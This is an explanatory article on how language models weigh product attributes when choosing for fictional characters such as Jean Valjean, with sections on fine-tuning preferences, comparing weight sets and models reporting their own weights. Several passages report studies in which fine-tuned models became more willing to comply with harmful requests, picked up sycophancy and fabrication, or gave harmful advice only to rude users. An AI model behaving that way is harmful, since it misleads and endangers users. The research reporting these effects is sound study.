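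The descriptions of the student and the business traveller practically determine how much weight each should put on price. When the company pays, that weight should be close to zero, so the implied amounts become absurdly large. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure for club access was 92,562 Hong Kong dollars, almost 30 times the price of the most expensive room. For the student, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, though a real student might pay slightly more for a booking she could cancel.

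Cherep and colleagues found the same all-or-nothing pattern with one-sentence descriptions of the user. When the prompt added "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products", the stated priority dominated the choice and largely suppressed the influence of other attributes.

Fuller records can capture an individual better. Xuan and colleagues simulated customers from real users' Reddit posts, including posts unrelated to the product, and the simulated customers predicted those users' preferences with about 88% accuracy.

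These experiments show that models respond to information about a user in the prompt, but not how much they assume about the user when the prompt contains only a name. The demographic profiles made little difference in the gambling study, but a model has few reasons to treat a nurse and a farmer differently when the choice is between gambles. It might have more when the choice is between vacuum cleaners.

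### Predicting what a character would do

Names of fictional characters are informative only if the model can infer from a character's story what they would decide. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Character is Destiny*, tested this ability with 1,462 decisions from 388 novels. In one, Valjean has become a respected mayor and must decide what to do when a court is about to convict an innocent man who resembles him. The model chooses from four options, such as staying silent or looking for a legal loophole. The correct answer is what Valjean does in the book, which is to reveal who he is.

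The wrong options were designed to be plausible for "an arbitrary person", so knowing what people usually do shouldn't be enough to pick the right one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What GPT-4 received about the character | Correct |
|---|---|
| Passages found by keyword search | 26% |
| Passages found by similarity of meaning | 36% |
| Automatic summary of the story so far | 45–47% |
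| Summary by a literary expert | 55% |
| Expert summary and passages | 63% |
| Expert summary and passages chosen to fit it | 68% |

Human readers who had the full text were right 92% of the time. But when people worked from the same summaries and passages as GPT-4, they scored 67% and 75% in the last two conditions, only a few points above the model. So most of the gap came from missing information about the character rather than a failure to reason about him. Claude 3.5 did about as well as GPT-4. These models are old, but researchers still use the test, as in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026).

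The experiment shows that a model given a good description of someone can do more than predict what an arbitrary person would do. The cereal question is harder because the prompt gives only Valjean's name, so the model depends on what it remembers from training, and because his honesty in court has no obvious bearing on how he would trade sugar against fibre.

### When sensible choices are evidence of a view

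Even when the fitted weights suit the character, they are evidence that the model used information about him only if such weights would be less likely without it. A model with no information about Valjean would probably also choose a cheap, healthy cereal, because most buyers like both qualities. Hindsight also makes it easier to see a fit. If the model had chosen expensive cereal, a reader could have explained that by Valjean's later wealth.

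A better test is to ask people who know the novels to predict, before seeing any results, where Valjean and Bourne should differ from the typical buyer. They might expect Valjean to care more about price across many products, and Bourne to care unusually strongly about a quiet vacuum because he needs to hear anyone approaching. The most useful predictions contradict the product's default, because a model relying only on general knowledge of buyers would get those cases wrong.

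The crossed data support the claim that the model assumes something about Valjean if his answers differ from the placeholder's in the predicted direction, and by clearly more than a trivial rewording would produce. If the same difference appears for cereals, vacuums and condos, the assumption is a general one, such as thrift. If it appears only for cereals, the assumption is narrower but may still be real, provided the difference appears in both halves of the pairs.

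A judge can test whether the weights depend on the agent by matching shuffled sets of weights to the agents' names. The agents could be ten readers' favourite characters, and the judge wouldn't be told which set belongs to which character. Guessing would get one match right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. If the judge does no better than guessing, the test has found no sign that the weights depend on the character in a recognisable way, even if each set looks sensible.

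Even a successful match could come from a stereotype. To check, the researcher can replace Valjean with an invented Frenchman of the same period and class, and separately describe Valjean's life without naming him. If the invented man gets the same weights, they reflect a stereotype of poor nineteenth-century Frenchmen. If the model produces those weights only when given Valjean's name or life story, it is using something specific to him.

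## Instilling weights by fine-tuning

The agents in the fine-tuning data have correct weights, unlike Jean Valjean, because the researcher invented them. These agents are used as a comparison for the native weights.

### From five random numbers to a trained model

Suppose Macbeth is choosing between condos, and his five weights, each drawn at random from between −100 and 100, are 62 for floor area, −31 for ceiling height, 8 for natural light, −50 for quiet and 20 for the building's age. He wants a large, old, noisy condo with low ceilings. A short program applies the weighted-sum rule to random pairs of condos, and each training example consists of the usual question and the letter of the condo he would choose.

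Atkinson and colleagues rescale the target weights the same way as the fitted ones, so the draws above become 100, −50, 13, −81 and 32.

Training reduces a loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct letter. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives each of the two letters a probability of 50%, and 0.02 if it gives the correct one 98%. After training, the researcher asks the model about new pairs of condos, because it could have memorised the answers to the old ones. The researcher then fits the same regression as for the unseen agents and correlates the learned weights with the target weights.

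Common sense can't predict random weights, so a high correlation with them after training must come from the examples. With 500 random weights, guesses made without the examples should have a correlation with the targets between −0.09 and 0.09. Running the model on the same test before fine-tuning confirms this and takes little compute.

### Results on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemma

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned with OpenAI's default settings, which meant three passes through the 5,000 examples in batches of ten, or 1,500 updates. Across all 500 weights, the learned values correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

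A correlation that high still leaves room for a fair number of wrong choices. When attribute values are random, two agents whose weights correlate at $r$ disagree on a share of pairs of roughly

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

At 0.85 this is 18%, or about one condo in six. The models probably did somewhat better than that, because the 50 new choices used to estimate each agent's learned weights give only approximate values. By a rough calculation, even a model that followed its targets perfectly would score only about 0.95.

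Few people can now repeat the experiment in its original form, and anyone starting today needs an open-weight model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

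Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters, which leave the model's own parameters fixed and add a small correction to each of its matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. They used adapters of rank 8, which have only 80,000 numbers to train for a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix that contains 25 million. All five models reached a correlation of about 0.9 between learned and target weights, so even a very small model can learn 100 sets of random preferences.

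These figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4o. Atkinson and colleagues computed a correlation over five weights for each character and averaged the results, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 weights. The Qwen3 models were also trained on many more examples. In the 32B run that the researchers studied most closely, which used 32 examples per update, the correlation was 0.82 after 1,000 updates (about 320 choices per character) and 0.92 after 3,000 (about 960). GPT-4o was trained on 50 choices per character, each shown three times. The 32B run also isn't typical, because the researchers picked its settings from 15 random combinations, partly for how accurately the model reported its weights.

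Fine-tuning can quickly add one more character to a model that can already do the task. Atkinson and colleagues did it with a rank-2 adapter and 24 updates. They kept only adapters that scored at least 0.9, so we know this can work but not how often. Training only part of the network can also work. When they trained only the first 10 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, the correlation still reached at least 0.75.

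They also tried 15 configurations on two Gemma-4 models, E4B and 31B. Several runs reached 0.9 or more, so the result is probably not specific to Qwen3. The runs differed sharply in whether the trained model could also report its weights.

### Teaching the letter or the logit gap

A letter tells the model which option the agent prefers, but not by how much. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on the strength of the preference as well. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the gap between the logits of A and B that an investor with the desired risk aversion $\beta^*$ should have:

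$$\Delta z^*=\kappa\,(\Delta\mu-\beta^*\,\Delta R)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of logits per percentage point of return. The main term of the loss is the squared difference between the model's actual gap and this target.

Buchanan and Foster had two target investors, one nearly risk-neutral ($\beta^*=0.0001$) and one more cautious ($\beta^*=0.0045$). In the earlier choice between portfolio A, with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 30%, both investors prefer B. A training example that contained only the letter would therefore be the same for both. With $\kappa=1$, however, the target gap is −5.9 for the first investor and −1.9 for the second, so the first should answer B 99.7% of the time and the second 87%.

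On portfolios left out of the training, the results were close to the targets:

| | Nearly risk-neutral | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| Target | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Estimate after training | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| 95% interval | 0.000081 to 0.000093 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, although they write that both lie inside. The estimates miss by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors, but this hardly matters in practice. For the choice between portfolios A and B, the larger miss amounts to about 0.05 percentage points of return, while the training moved the cautious model by about 4 points.

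The wording of the question is a bigger worry, since the compact list alone had brought the untrained model's risk aversion almost down to the lower target. Buchanan and Foster evaluated the trained models with the main experiment's wording. Until someone repeats the measurement with the compact list, we won't know whether fine-tuning instilled a risk attitude or a response to one particular prompt.

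Both targets are also less risk-averse than the starting model but not risk-seeking, so training never had to reverse the sign of a weight. Random targets would have required a reversal about half the time. A risk-seeking investor would be a harder test, since none of the twelve models is risk-seeking by default.

Some methods use a training target that is more informative than a single answer letter but less exact than a gap calculated from known weights. *Utility Engineering* asked simulated citizens to vote on pairs of outcomes and trained the model to match the share of votes for each outcome. If seven citizens in ten choose the first outcome, the model should choose it 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 logits. But the votes don't come from known weights, so a researcher can check the trained model only against the votes.

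Training on letters is still the more practical method when the researcher can't see the logits or write a custom loss. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used it to fine-tune GPT-4o for economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The examples gave the best move for either a purely self-interested player or one who also considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The fine-tuned agents followed these preferences more closely than the original model, which tended either to cooperate too much or to ignore moral considerations. Letters also resemble real customer data, since a purchase history shows what a shopper bought but not how close the decision was.

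### How the training can fail

The simplest reason fine-tuning fails is too few examples. When this happens, the model answers the training pairs correctly but does much worse on new ones, and the learned weights keep moving towards the targets as more training data are added. Measuring the correlation at several checkpoints, as Atkinson and colleagues did, shows whether it has levelled off. A single measurement at 1,000 updates would have understated what Qwen3-32B could learn.

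A less visible failure is to learn only the signs of the weights. Imagine a model that has worked out that Macbeth likes floor area and dislikes quiet, but treats all five attributes as equally important. If the targets are uniform between −100 and 100, its weights correlate with them at

$$\frac{E|w|}{\sqrt{E(w^2)}}=\frac{50}{57.7}\approx 0.87$$

where $E$ denotes an average over the draws. This is as high as the correlation for GPT-4o-mini and slightly higher than the one for GPT-4o. The 2025 correlations therefore show that the models learned which way each attribute counts for each agent, but they don't show that the models learned how much. Such a model would choose correctly on about five pairs in six, so only about eight of the 50 examples per agent could teach it that some attributes matter more than others.

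On Atkinson and colleagues' per-character measure, a model that learned only the signs of the weights would score about 0.9 if the weights were estimated without error. Qwen3-32B's score of 0.92 is therefore modest evidence that it learned their sizes too. Buchanan and Foster's result is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning can instil sizes, because risk aversion is a ratio of two weights. However, they trained on gaps rather than letters. For models trained on letters, the direct test is to correlate the absolute values of the learned and target weights. This correlation will be near zero if the model learned only the signs.

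The loss can also fall because the model is learning the answer format. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B put about 10% of its probability on tokens other than A and B. Moving that probability onto the two letters would lower the loss by about 0.1 without teaching the model anything about an agent's preferences. If the loss then stays near 0.69, the model has learned to answer with a letter but is guessing which one. If A is correct more often than B in the examples, the model can get slightly below 0.69 by favouring A, so the researcher should make each letter correct equally often. The researcher can also change the format after training to check that the model learned more than the format. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B without reasoning and then let it reason before choosing. By the end of training, its choices followed the targets about as well with reasoning as without.

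A model may also attach the weights to the wrong part of the prompt. Since only Macbeth buys condos in the 2025 data, the model could learn preferences about condos that it would apply to anyone. If it is asked which condo Thor would prefer and gives him Macbeth's odd preference for low ceilings, it has attached the weights to condos rather than to Macbeth.

Finally, a model can reach its target weights and become less consistent in other ways. Buchanan and Foster first trained two models, one cautious and one nearly risk-neutral, on little more than the gaps. Both reached the desired risk aversion, but the nearly risk-neutral model chose the first of two identical portfolios 57% of the time. Both also became worse at ignoring an irrelevant third option. Their score on this measure, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.59 for the cautious model and 0.36 for the nearly risk-neutral one.

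Part of that fall comes from larger logits, because training made each percentage point of return worth 17 to 19 times as many logits as before. Measured in percentage points of return, the effect of the irrelevant option shrank from about 4 points to 1.3 and 2.1. Which measure matters depends on how people will use the model. The model with the smaller effect in points is less likely to change its choice at temperature 0, but its larger shift in logits changes the odds more when it samples answers.

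Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for favouring a label, for changing the odds when an inferior option appears, and for several other inconsistencies. The scores rose to 0.80 and 0.95, and the bias towards the first portfolio disappeared. However, five of 120 chains of preferences in the cautious model now formed a cycle, where almost none had before.

All of these tests use portfolios, so they can't show whether fine-tuning damaged anything else the model does. A researcher can check by giving the starting model and the preference-trained model the same unrelated questions, including the choices for unseen agents, and comparing the answers.

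## Comparing native and fine-tuned weights

Valjean's weight on sugar has no counterpart among Macbeth's weights for condos, so we can't correlate the two sets. We can only compare their general shape. When five target weights are drawn at random, the largest makes up about a third of the total absolute weight on average. If a model put 70% of its absolute weight for Valjean on price, its rule would be more lopsided than those of nearly all the invented agents.

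Any closer comparison requires two sets of weights for the same agent and product. Comparing the starting model's weights for Macbeth's condos with the trained model's shows how much of the default remains after training. The two models should have the same weights for Valjean's cereals, unless training on other agents also changed the model's choices for him.

### Putting both sets on one scale

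Fine-tuning can change the size of every weight without changing the preference. An extra percentage point of expected return moved Llama 3.1 8B's logit gap by 0.039 before Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned it, and by 0.72 in the more cautious of their two fine-tuned versions. The raw weight on risk rose about ninefold, from 0.00035 to 0.0033, even though the model's risk aversion halved. Anyone comparing only the raw weights would wrongly conclude that training had made the model much more risk-averse.

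Dividing each weight by $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, the length of the set, removes differences in scale and depends less on any single weight than setting the largest to 100. The similarity between two sets $a$ and $b$ is then their cosine:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2\,\sum b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

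Both sets of weights should also come from the same number of choices, because the prior shrinks estimates more when the sample is small. The 2025 study used 100 choices per unseen agent and 50 per trained one, so the same preference would look about a fifth larger in an unseen agent.

### Separating sign from size

The weights below are invented. They describe a model choosing a vacuum system for Jason Bourne before and after some training. The example uses price instead of hose reach.

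| | Suction | Noise | Capacity | Price | Filtration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| After | 1 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

Before training, the model mostly looks for a powerful, quiet machine. Afterwards it looks for a cheap one with a large tank. Yet the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the rows is high. The products of the paired weights add up to 19, the means are 0.4 and 0, and the squared deviations from those means add up to 23.2 and 24, so

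$$r=\frac{19}{\sqrt{23.2\times 24}}\approx 0.81$$

Without their signs, the rows are 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 3, 3, 1, and their correlation is −0.25. The first figure was high only because of the signs. A rule that gives all five attributes equal weight, with the right signs, correlates at 0.91 with the first row and 0.93 with the second, so it resembles each row more than the rows resemble each other. A customer would notice the difference between the two sets of weights, because they would lead to different choices in about one in five random pairs of vacuums.

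The Pearson correlation also depends on how the attributes are named. If the researcher lists "quietness" instead of "noise" and "savings" instead of "price", every weight in the table becomes positive. The preferences are the same, but the correlation falls from 0.81 to −0.25 because the calculation subtracts each row's mean, and the new names change the means. The cosine is 0.79 with either set of names. The names matter less for target weights, because a random weight is equally likely to be positive under either name. Native weights mostly follow common sense, so their correlation can partly reflect the wording of the attribute list.

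Common sense also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If two sets of weights have the same signs, but sizes drawn independently between 0 and 100, their expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{(E|w|)^2}{E(w^2)}=\frac{50^2}{3333}=0.75$$

A similarity of 0.75 between learned and target weights would show that the model had learned from the examples, because the target weights have random signs that it could not have guessed. Two models' native weights might be just as similar simply because both models treat noise as bad and suction as good.

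A researcher can calculate this baseline from the actual data by keeping every sign in place and shuffling the five sizes within each agent. If the real weights are no more similar than the shuffled ones, the two models' weights match only in sign. Correlating the absolute values, as with learned and target weights, is more direct but needs many agents, because with only five weights per agent, unrelated sizes often correlate at 0.5 or more in either direction.

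### Correcting for noisy estimates

Errors in the estimated weights make two models look less alike than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}}$$

To apply the correction, the researcher can ask both models about the same pairs and split the pairs into two halves. $r_{aa}$ is the correlation between the starting model's weights estimated from each half, and $r_{bb}$ is the same for the trained model. $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between the starting model's weights from one half and the trained model's weights from the other. If $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are both 0.6 and $r_{ab}$ is 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.75.

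$r_{ab}$ uses opposite halves because chance correlations between attributes in any set of random pairs can distort both models' weights in the same direction. Estimating both from the same pairs would then overstate their agreement.

The correction enlarges the margin of error along with the correlation, and with unreliable weights it can give impossible values above 1. It also can't remove an effect of the prompt's wording, because both halves use the same wording. Absolute values of the weights need their own reliabilities, which are usually lower because much of the agreement between signed weights comes from their signs.

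### How much of the default survives training

The starting model probably assumes that Macbeth, like most people, would enjoy a quiet condo with high ceilings, but the fine-tuning examples train it to assume the opposite. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that such common-sense assumptions explain why the learned weights deviate from their targets.

The study's best evidence on this comes from a control designed to check that the trained models weren't reporting their weights by guessing what people usually like. The researchers asked the starting models to report weights for the same 100 agents. Those reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

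A report is an imperfect guide to native weights, so these figures probably understate any residue. For the unseen agents, GPT-4o's reports correlated with its native weights at 0.46. Suppose that the starting model's reports for Macbeth and the other trained agents are equally accurate, and that they are related to the learned weights only through the native ones. The correlations then multiply:

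$$r(\text{report, learned})=r(\text{report, native})\times r(\text{native, learned})$$

Dividing 0.10 by 0.46 gives a correlation of about 0.2 between GPT-4o's native and learned weights.

This estimate is rough. With 500 weights, the 95% interval around 0.10 runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, which becomes 0.03 to 0.41 after dividing by 0.46. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives approximately zero, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.2. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the assumptions. The 0.46 comes from a preference-trained GPT-4o choosing for different agents, and if the starting model's figure were 0.3, the estimate would rise to 0.33. Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3 models larger than 0.6 billion parameters reported their native weights better than chance before any preference fine-tuning, and that accuracy increased with size. The starting GPT-4o's reports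 therefore probably contain some information about its native weights, though we don't know how much.

The random targets also limit how much of the native weights can remain in the learned ones. GPT-4o's learned weights correlated with the targets at 0.84, so the targets account for 71% of their variance. Native weights are related to the targets only by chance, so they can account for at most the remaining 29%, which limits their correlation with the learned weights to 0.54. About 10% of the variance is probably estimation error, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.44. A correlation of 0.2 would account for just 4% of the variance, about a seventh of what the targets leave unexplained. If that estimate is right, common sense explains only a small part of why the learned weights differ from the targets. Estimation error could explain more, and so could a failure to learn how much each attribute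 matters.

If learned weights were five parts target and one part native, their correlation with the native weights would be about 0.2. The next table applies this mixture to Macbeth's target weights and invented native weights.

| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Natural light | Quiet | Building's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | −50 | 13 | −81 | 32 |
| Native (invented) | 80 | 40 | 70 | 100 | −40 |
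| Mixture | 97 | −35 | 23 | −51 | 20 |

Every sign still matches the target. The biggest change is in Macbeth's dislike of quiet, where training had to overcome the strongest default. An agent with the mixed weights would choose a different condo from the target agent in about 7% of random pairs.

Measuring the residue directly takes one more set of choices. The researcher has the starting model choose condos for Macbeth, fits its native weights, does the same for the other trained agents, and then runs a regression across all of them:

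$$w_{\text{learned}}=a\,w_{\text{target}}+b\,w_{\text{native}}+e$$

The coefficient $b$ measures how strongly the default still influences the model after fine-tuning. The regression has to include the target because random targets can correlate with common sense by chance. If the target were left out, that correlation would make a perfectly trained model appear to have kept some of its default.

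Atkinson and colleagues have already collected most of the data this requires. For each of their 100 characters, they computed the correlation between the original Qwen3-32B's weights and the same model's weights after 1,000 updates. They used these correlations only to colour the points in a plot on another question, and their text doesn't give the values. Repeating the regression on their model after 3,000 updates would be a further test. If the deviations from target come from common sense, $b$ should shrink as the choices move closer to the targets.

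### Testing whether other agents' defaults change

Plunkett and colleagues report no choices by the starting models for Valjean, Bourne and the other unseen agents, so we don't know whether fine-tuning left the weights for those agents unchanged. Testing this requires no new training if the original models are available, because the public repository includes all 100 unseen agents with their products and attributes. The test would take 10,000 questions per starting model, ideally on the same pairs used for the fine-tuned models.

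Even a small change should be visible in the raw answers. Two sets of weights with a cosine of 0.99 give different answers on about 4.5% of random pairs, or 450 of the 10,000. A difference of this size would still need explaining, because training could change Valjean's weights in several ways. If many trained agents happened to like noise, the model might give noise a less negative weight when choosing for Bourne. Where common sense suggests a preference, about half the target weights go against it, so the model could also learn that characters in this kind of question have strange tastes and weaken all its defaults. Or the weights might change simply because any fine-tuning changes a model.

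A placebo would measure the last of these effects. To make one, the researcher fine-tunes another copy of the starting model on the same 5,000 questions, using the starting model's own answers as the training labels. This copy gets the same practice with the format without learning new preferences. Random answers would make a poor placebo because they would teach the model to be indifferent between the options.

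Training on another model's answers could transfer that model's preferences. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on text from three other models. With text from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with how Qwen had differed from it before training. With text from Nemotron-120B, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

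A researcher can separate the transfer of particular tastes from a general weakening of the weights by training one model on the original targets and another on the same targets with every sign reversed. Suppose Bourne's weight on noise is −40 in the starting model, −25 after the original training and −35 after the reversed training. The two trained models average −30, so training in general moved the weight 10 points towards zero. Half the difference between them, 5 points, comes from the particular targets.

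With only one trained model, a regression can attempt the same separation:

$$\Delta_j=c-\delta\,n_j+\lambda\,t_j+e_j$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in an unseen agent's weight on attribute $j$, $n_j$ is the starting model's weight, and $t_j$ is the average target weight on similar attributes in the fine-tuning data. A positive $\delta$ means the defaults weakened, and a positive $\lambda$ means the trained preferences carried over to similar attributes. The researcher should decide which attributes count as similar before seeing the results, and reverse the sign for opposites, such as "noise" in one list and "quiet" in the other. The starting weights $n_j$ should also come from different pairs than the changes do. Otherwise, a weight overestimated by chance would seem to shrink after training even if nothing had changed.

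Because the targets are random, the researcher can check $\lambda$ by shuffling the target weights among the trained attributes a thousand times and counting how often the shuffled data give a $\lambda$ as large as the real one.

The 2025 data are poorly suited to detecting this kind of transfer because random targets mostly cancel out. If 12 trained agents had a noise attribute, their average weight on it would typically be within about 17 points of zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. A more sensitive test would make all the trained agents like noise and leave their other weights random. If the model still picks a quiet vacuum for Bourne, random targets are very unlikely to have changed his weight on noise.

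*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has a similar before-and-after design. It fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and had each model answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing various characters. One of its hypotheses is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In a study of attribute weights, such damage would make Valjean's and Bourne's preferences for the same product more alike. A regression on changes in individual weights could miss this, so it would help to have several agents make choices about the same product before and after training.

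### How far narrow training spreads

Other experiments show that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples often changes behaviour on other tasks, though usually less than on the trained task. Hunter and colleagues trained or prompted three models to show more of one trait at a time, using 24 traits such as cooperation and risk affinity. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait. Some side effects were hard to foresee. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

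Much of this movement had little to do with the trait being taught. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of each model on neutral examples meant to teach no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved the traits about half as far as training on another trait typically did. Across the three models, the side effects of a new fine-tuning run had a correlation of 0.58 with the average side effects of the other runs.

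In Qwen3.5-9B, the traits drifted towards their levels in the base model, the version before post-training. The drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. If GPT-4o drifted in the same way, OpenAI's post-training would have less influence on the weights Plunkett and colleagues measured for Valjean than on the starting model's weights. But the trait study trained on full written answers, which carry cues about tone, manners and much else. Preference fine-tuning uses single-letter answers, which carry almost no such cues, so its side effects may be smaller.

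*Story Imprinting* (2026) is closer to the case of Macbeth and Valjean because it concerns preferences that pass from fictional characters to someone else. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which a helpful character's body language suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheet work. The character never mentioned this preference and gave good advice either way. The model then chose which of two tasks it would rather do itself.

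| Fine-tuning of Kimi-K2.6 | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral stories | 43% | 36% |
| Character likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Character dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The training did not include logic puzzles or comforting media, yet stories about a character who liked spreadsheets made the model choose puzzles much more often. Stories about a character who disliked spreadsheets had little effect, with the model choosing puzzles 32% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral stories.

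Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows why a placebo is necessary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 chose charities focused on future generations over charities for people alive today 16% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on stories in which some characters argued for each side, and varied which side had graduates of elite universities. When those graduates favoured the future, the model chose the future-focused charity 72% of the time. In the placebo, which assigned universities at random, the figure was 69%, so the graduates' opinions explain little of the increase.

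The model's default persona also took on more habits from characters that resembled it. In one comparison, it copied a helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and a dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it copied the dismissive character's quirk more often than the helpful character's. If preference fine-tuning works similarly, training on Macbeth should affect the model's choices for another ambitious Scottish nobleman more than its choices for Bourne. A test that uses only agents very different from Macbeth could miss this effect.

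Character traits can also spread from one subject to others. *Story Imprinting* trained models on fiction and tested them in ordinary conversations. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on a character's answers in a single domain and tested them in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and a habit of making things up carried over strongly, and an "evil" character's malice carried over more weakly.

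Adjusting the training settings may not be enough to prevent this. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how well models learned a behaviour in one domain with how much they showed it in another. For each pair of domains, the results fell along roughly the same line across model families, sizes and common training settings, provided training updated every layer. Settings that reduced spread to the other domain therefore generally reduced learning too. However, updating only the last three layers could preserve the learning without the unsafe transfer. For preference fine-tuning, these results suggest rechecking unseen agents for changes whenever longer training brings the learned weights closer to their targets.

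Mixing in unrelated data may also help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found signs of the training topic in their internal activity, even on random web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples greatly reduced these traces, though one small model also learned less from the fine-tuning. The traces don't prove that a model's choices have changed, so the researcher would still need to compare the answers for Valjean.

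There is also evidence that a model can limit what it learns to particular circumstances. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Similarly, a model might apply Macbeth's dislike of quiet only when the prompt mentions Macbeth, or perhaps only when it mentions condos.

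The 2025 training data make this kind of separation more likely. In the spreadsheet stories, every example pushed the model's preferences in the same direction, so a general change in preference fitted all of them. Plunkett and colleagues used 100 agents with unrelated random weights, so a general liking for noise would improve the model's predictions for some agents and worsen them for others. Plunkett and colleagues are therefore probably close to right to describe the native weights as unchanged, at least with respect to the transfer of specific tastes. A general weakening of defaults or a drift towards the base model is more plausible, because random targets would not cancel either one.

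## Asking the model for its weights

All the weights so far come from regressions on a model's choices. Asking the model how much sugar matters to Jean Valjean would be much less work, if the answer were reliable. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether such answers are reliable, for both trained and unseen agents, by comparing the weights the models reported with the weights their choices implied. Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation between the two the faithfulness of the reports.

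### The report prompt

The report prompt is nearly identical to the choice prompt. The model again imagines being Jason Bourne and sees two vacuum systems with five figures each. But under the label "INTROSPECTION TASK", it must state "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", giving one number from −100 to 100 per attribute and leaving out its decision.

The prompt refers to a decision that the model never writes down. Plunkett and colleagues wanted the model to be in the position of choosing, but a model that had just answered B could infer from that answer that suction matters. They therefore left the decision out and ran each report in a new conversation with no earlier choices. They collected ten reports per agent, dropped any that omitted or invented attributes, and averaged the rest, while Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24.

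Each report prompt shows a different pair of vacuums, but the pair shouldn't change how much Bourne cares about noise. If the reported weight on noise varies between −80 and −20 across pairs, it probably reflects the vacuums in the prompt rather than a stable preference. The average hides this variation, so the spread is worth publishing too.

The prompt also doesn't explain what a negative number means. "How heavily" suggests importance, which has no sign, so a model might give noise a weight of 50 to mean that it matters. The weights assumed for Bourne earlier were 2 for suction, −1 for noise, 0.5 each for capacity and hose reach, and 1 for filtration. A report of 100, −50, 25, 25 and 50 correlates perfectly with them. Changing the noise weight in that report from −50 to 50 lowers the correlation to 0.56.

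### Accuracy before and after introspection training

Plunkett and colleagues measured faithfulness before and after a second round of fine-tuning, which used examples of correct reports. They call this second round introspection training, though they take no position on whether the models introspect.

| Weights | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled by fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
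| Instilled by fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Native | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The 95% intervals for the instilled weights extend about 0.08 either side of the figures before training and 0.06 after it.

The first column shows that the models could partly report the weights they had learned for Macbeth and Thor, even though they had seen only example choices and never a weight. The reports were still a rough guide to behaviour. By the earlier approximation, two sets of weights lead to different choices in about 32% of random pairs when they correlate at 0.54, and in about 24% when they correlate at 0.74.

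Introspection training for the instilled weights used only 50 examples, each pairing the report prompt for one agent with that agent's weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained on the first 50 agents and tested on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results, so no model was tested on agents whose correct weights were in its introspection training examples.

The answers in the examples were the target weights, not the learned weights that the model actually used. The learned weights may deviate from the targets toward common sense, and training on them could have taught the model to predict those deviations. The targets were random, so training on them avoided this problem. Perfect reports of the targets would have scored 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, because that is how closely the learned weights follow the targets. The actual scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are fairly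 close to these.

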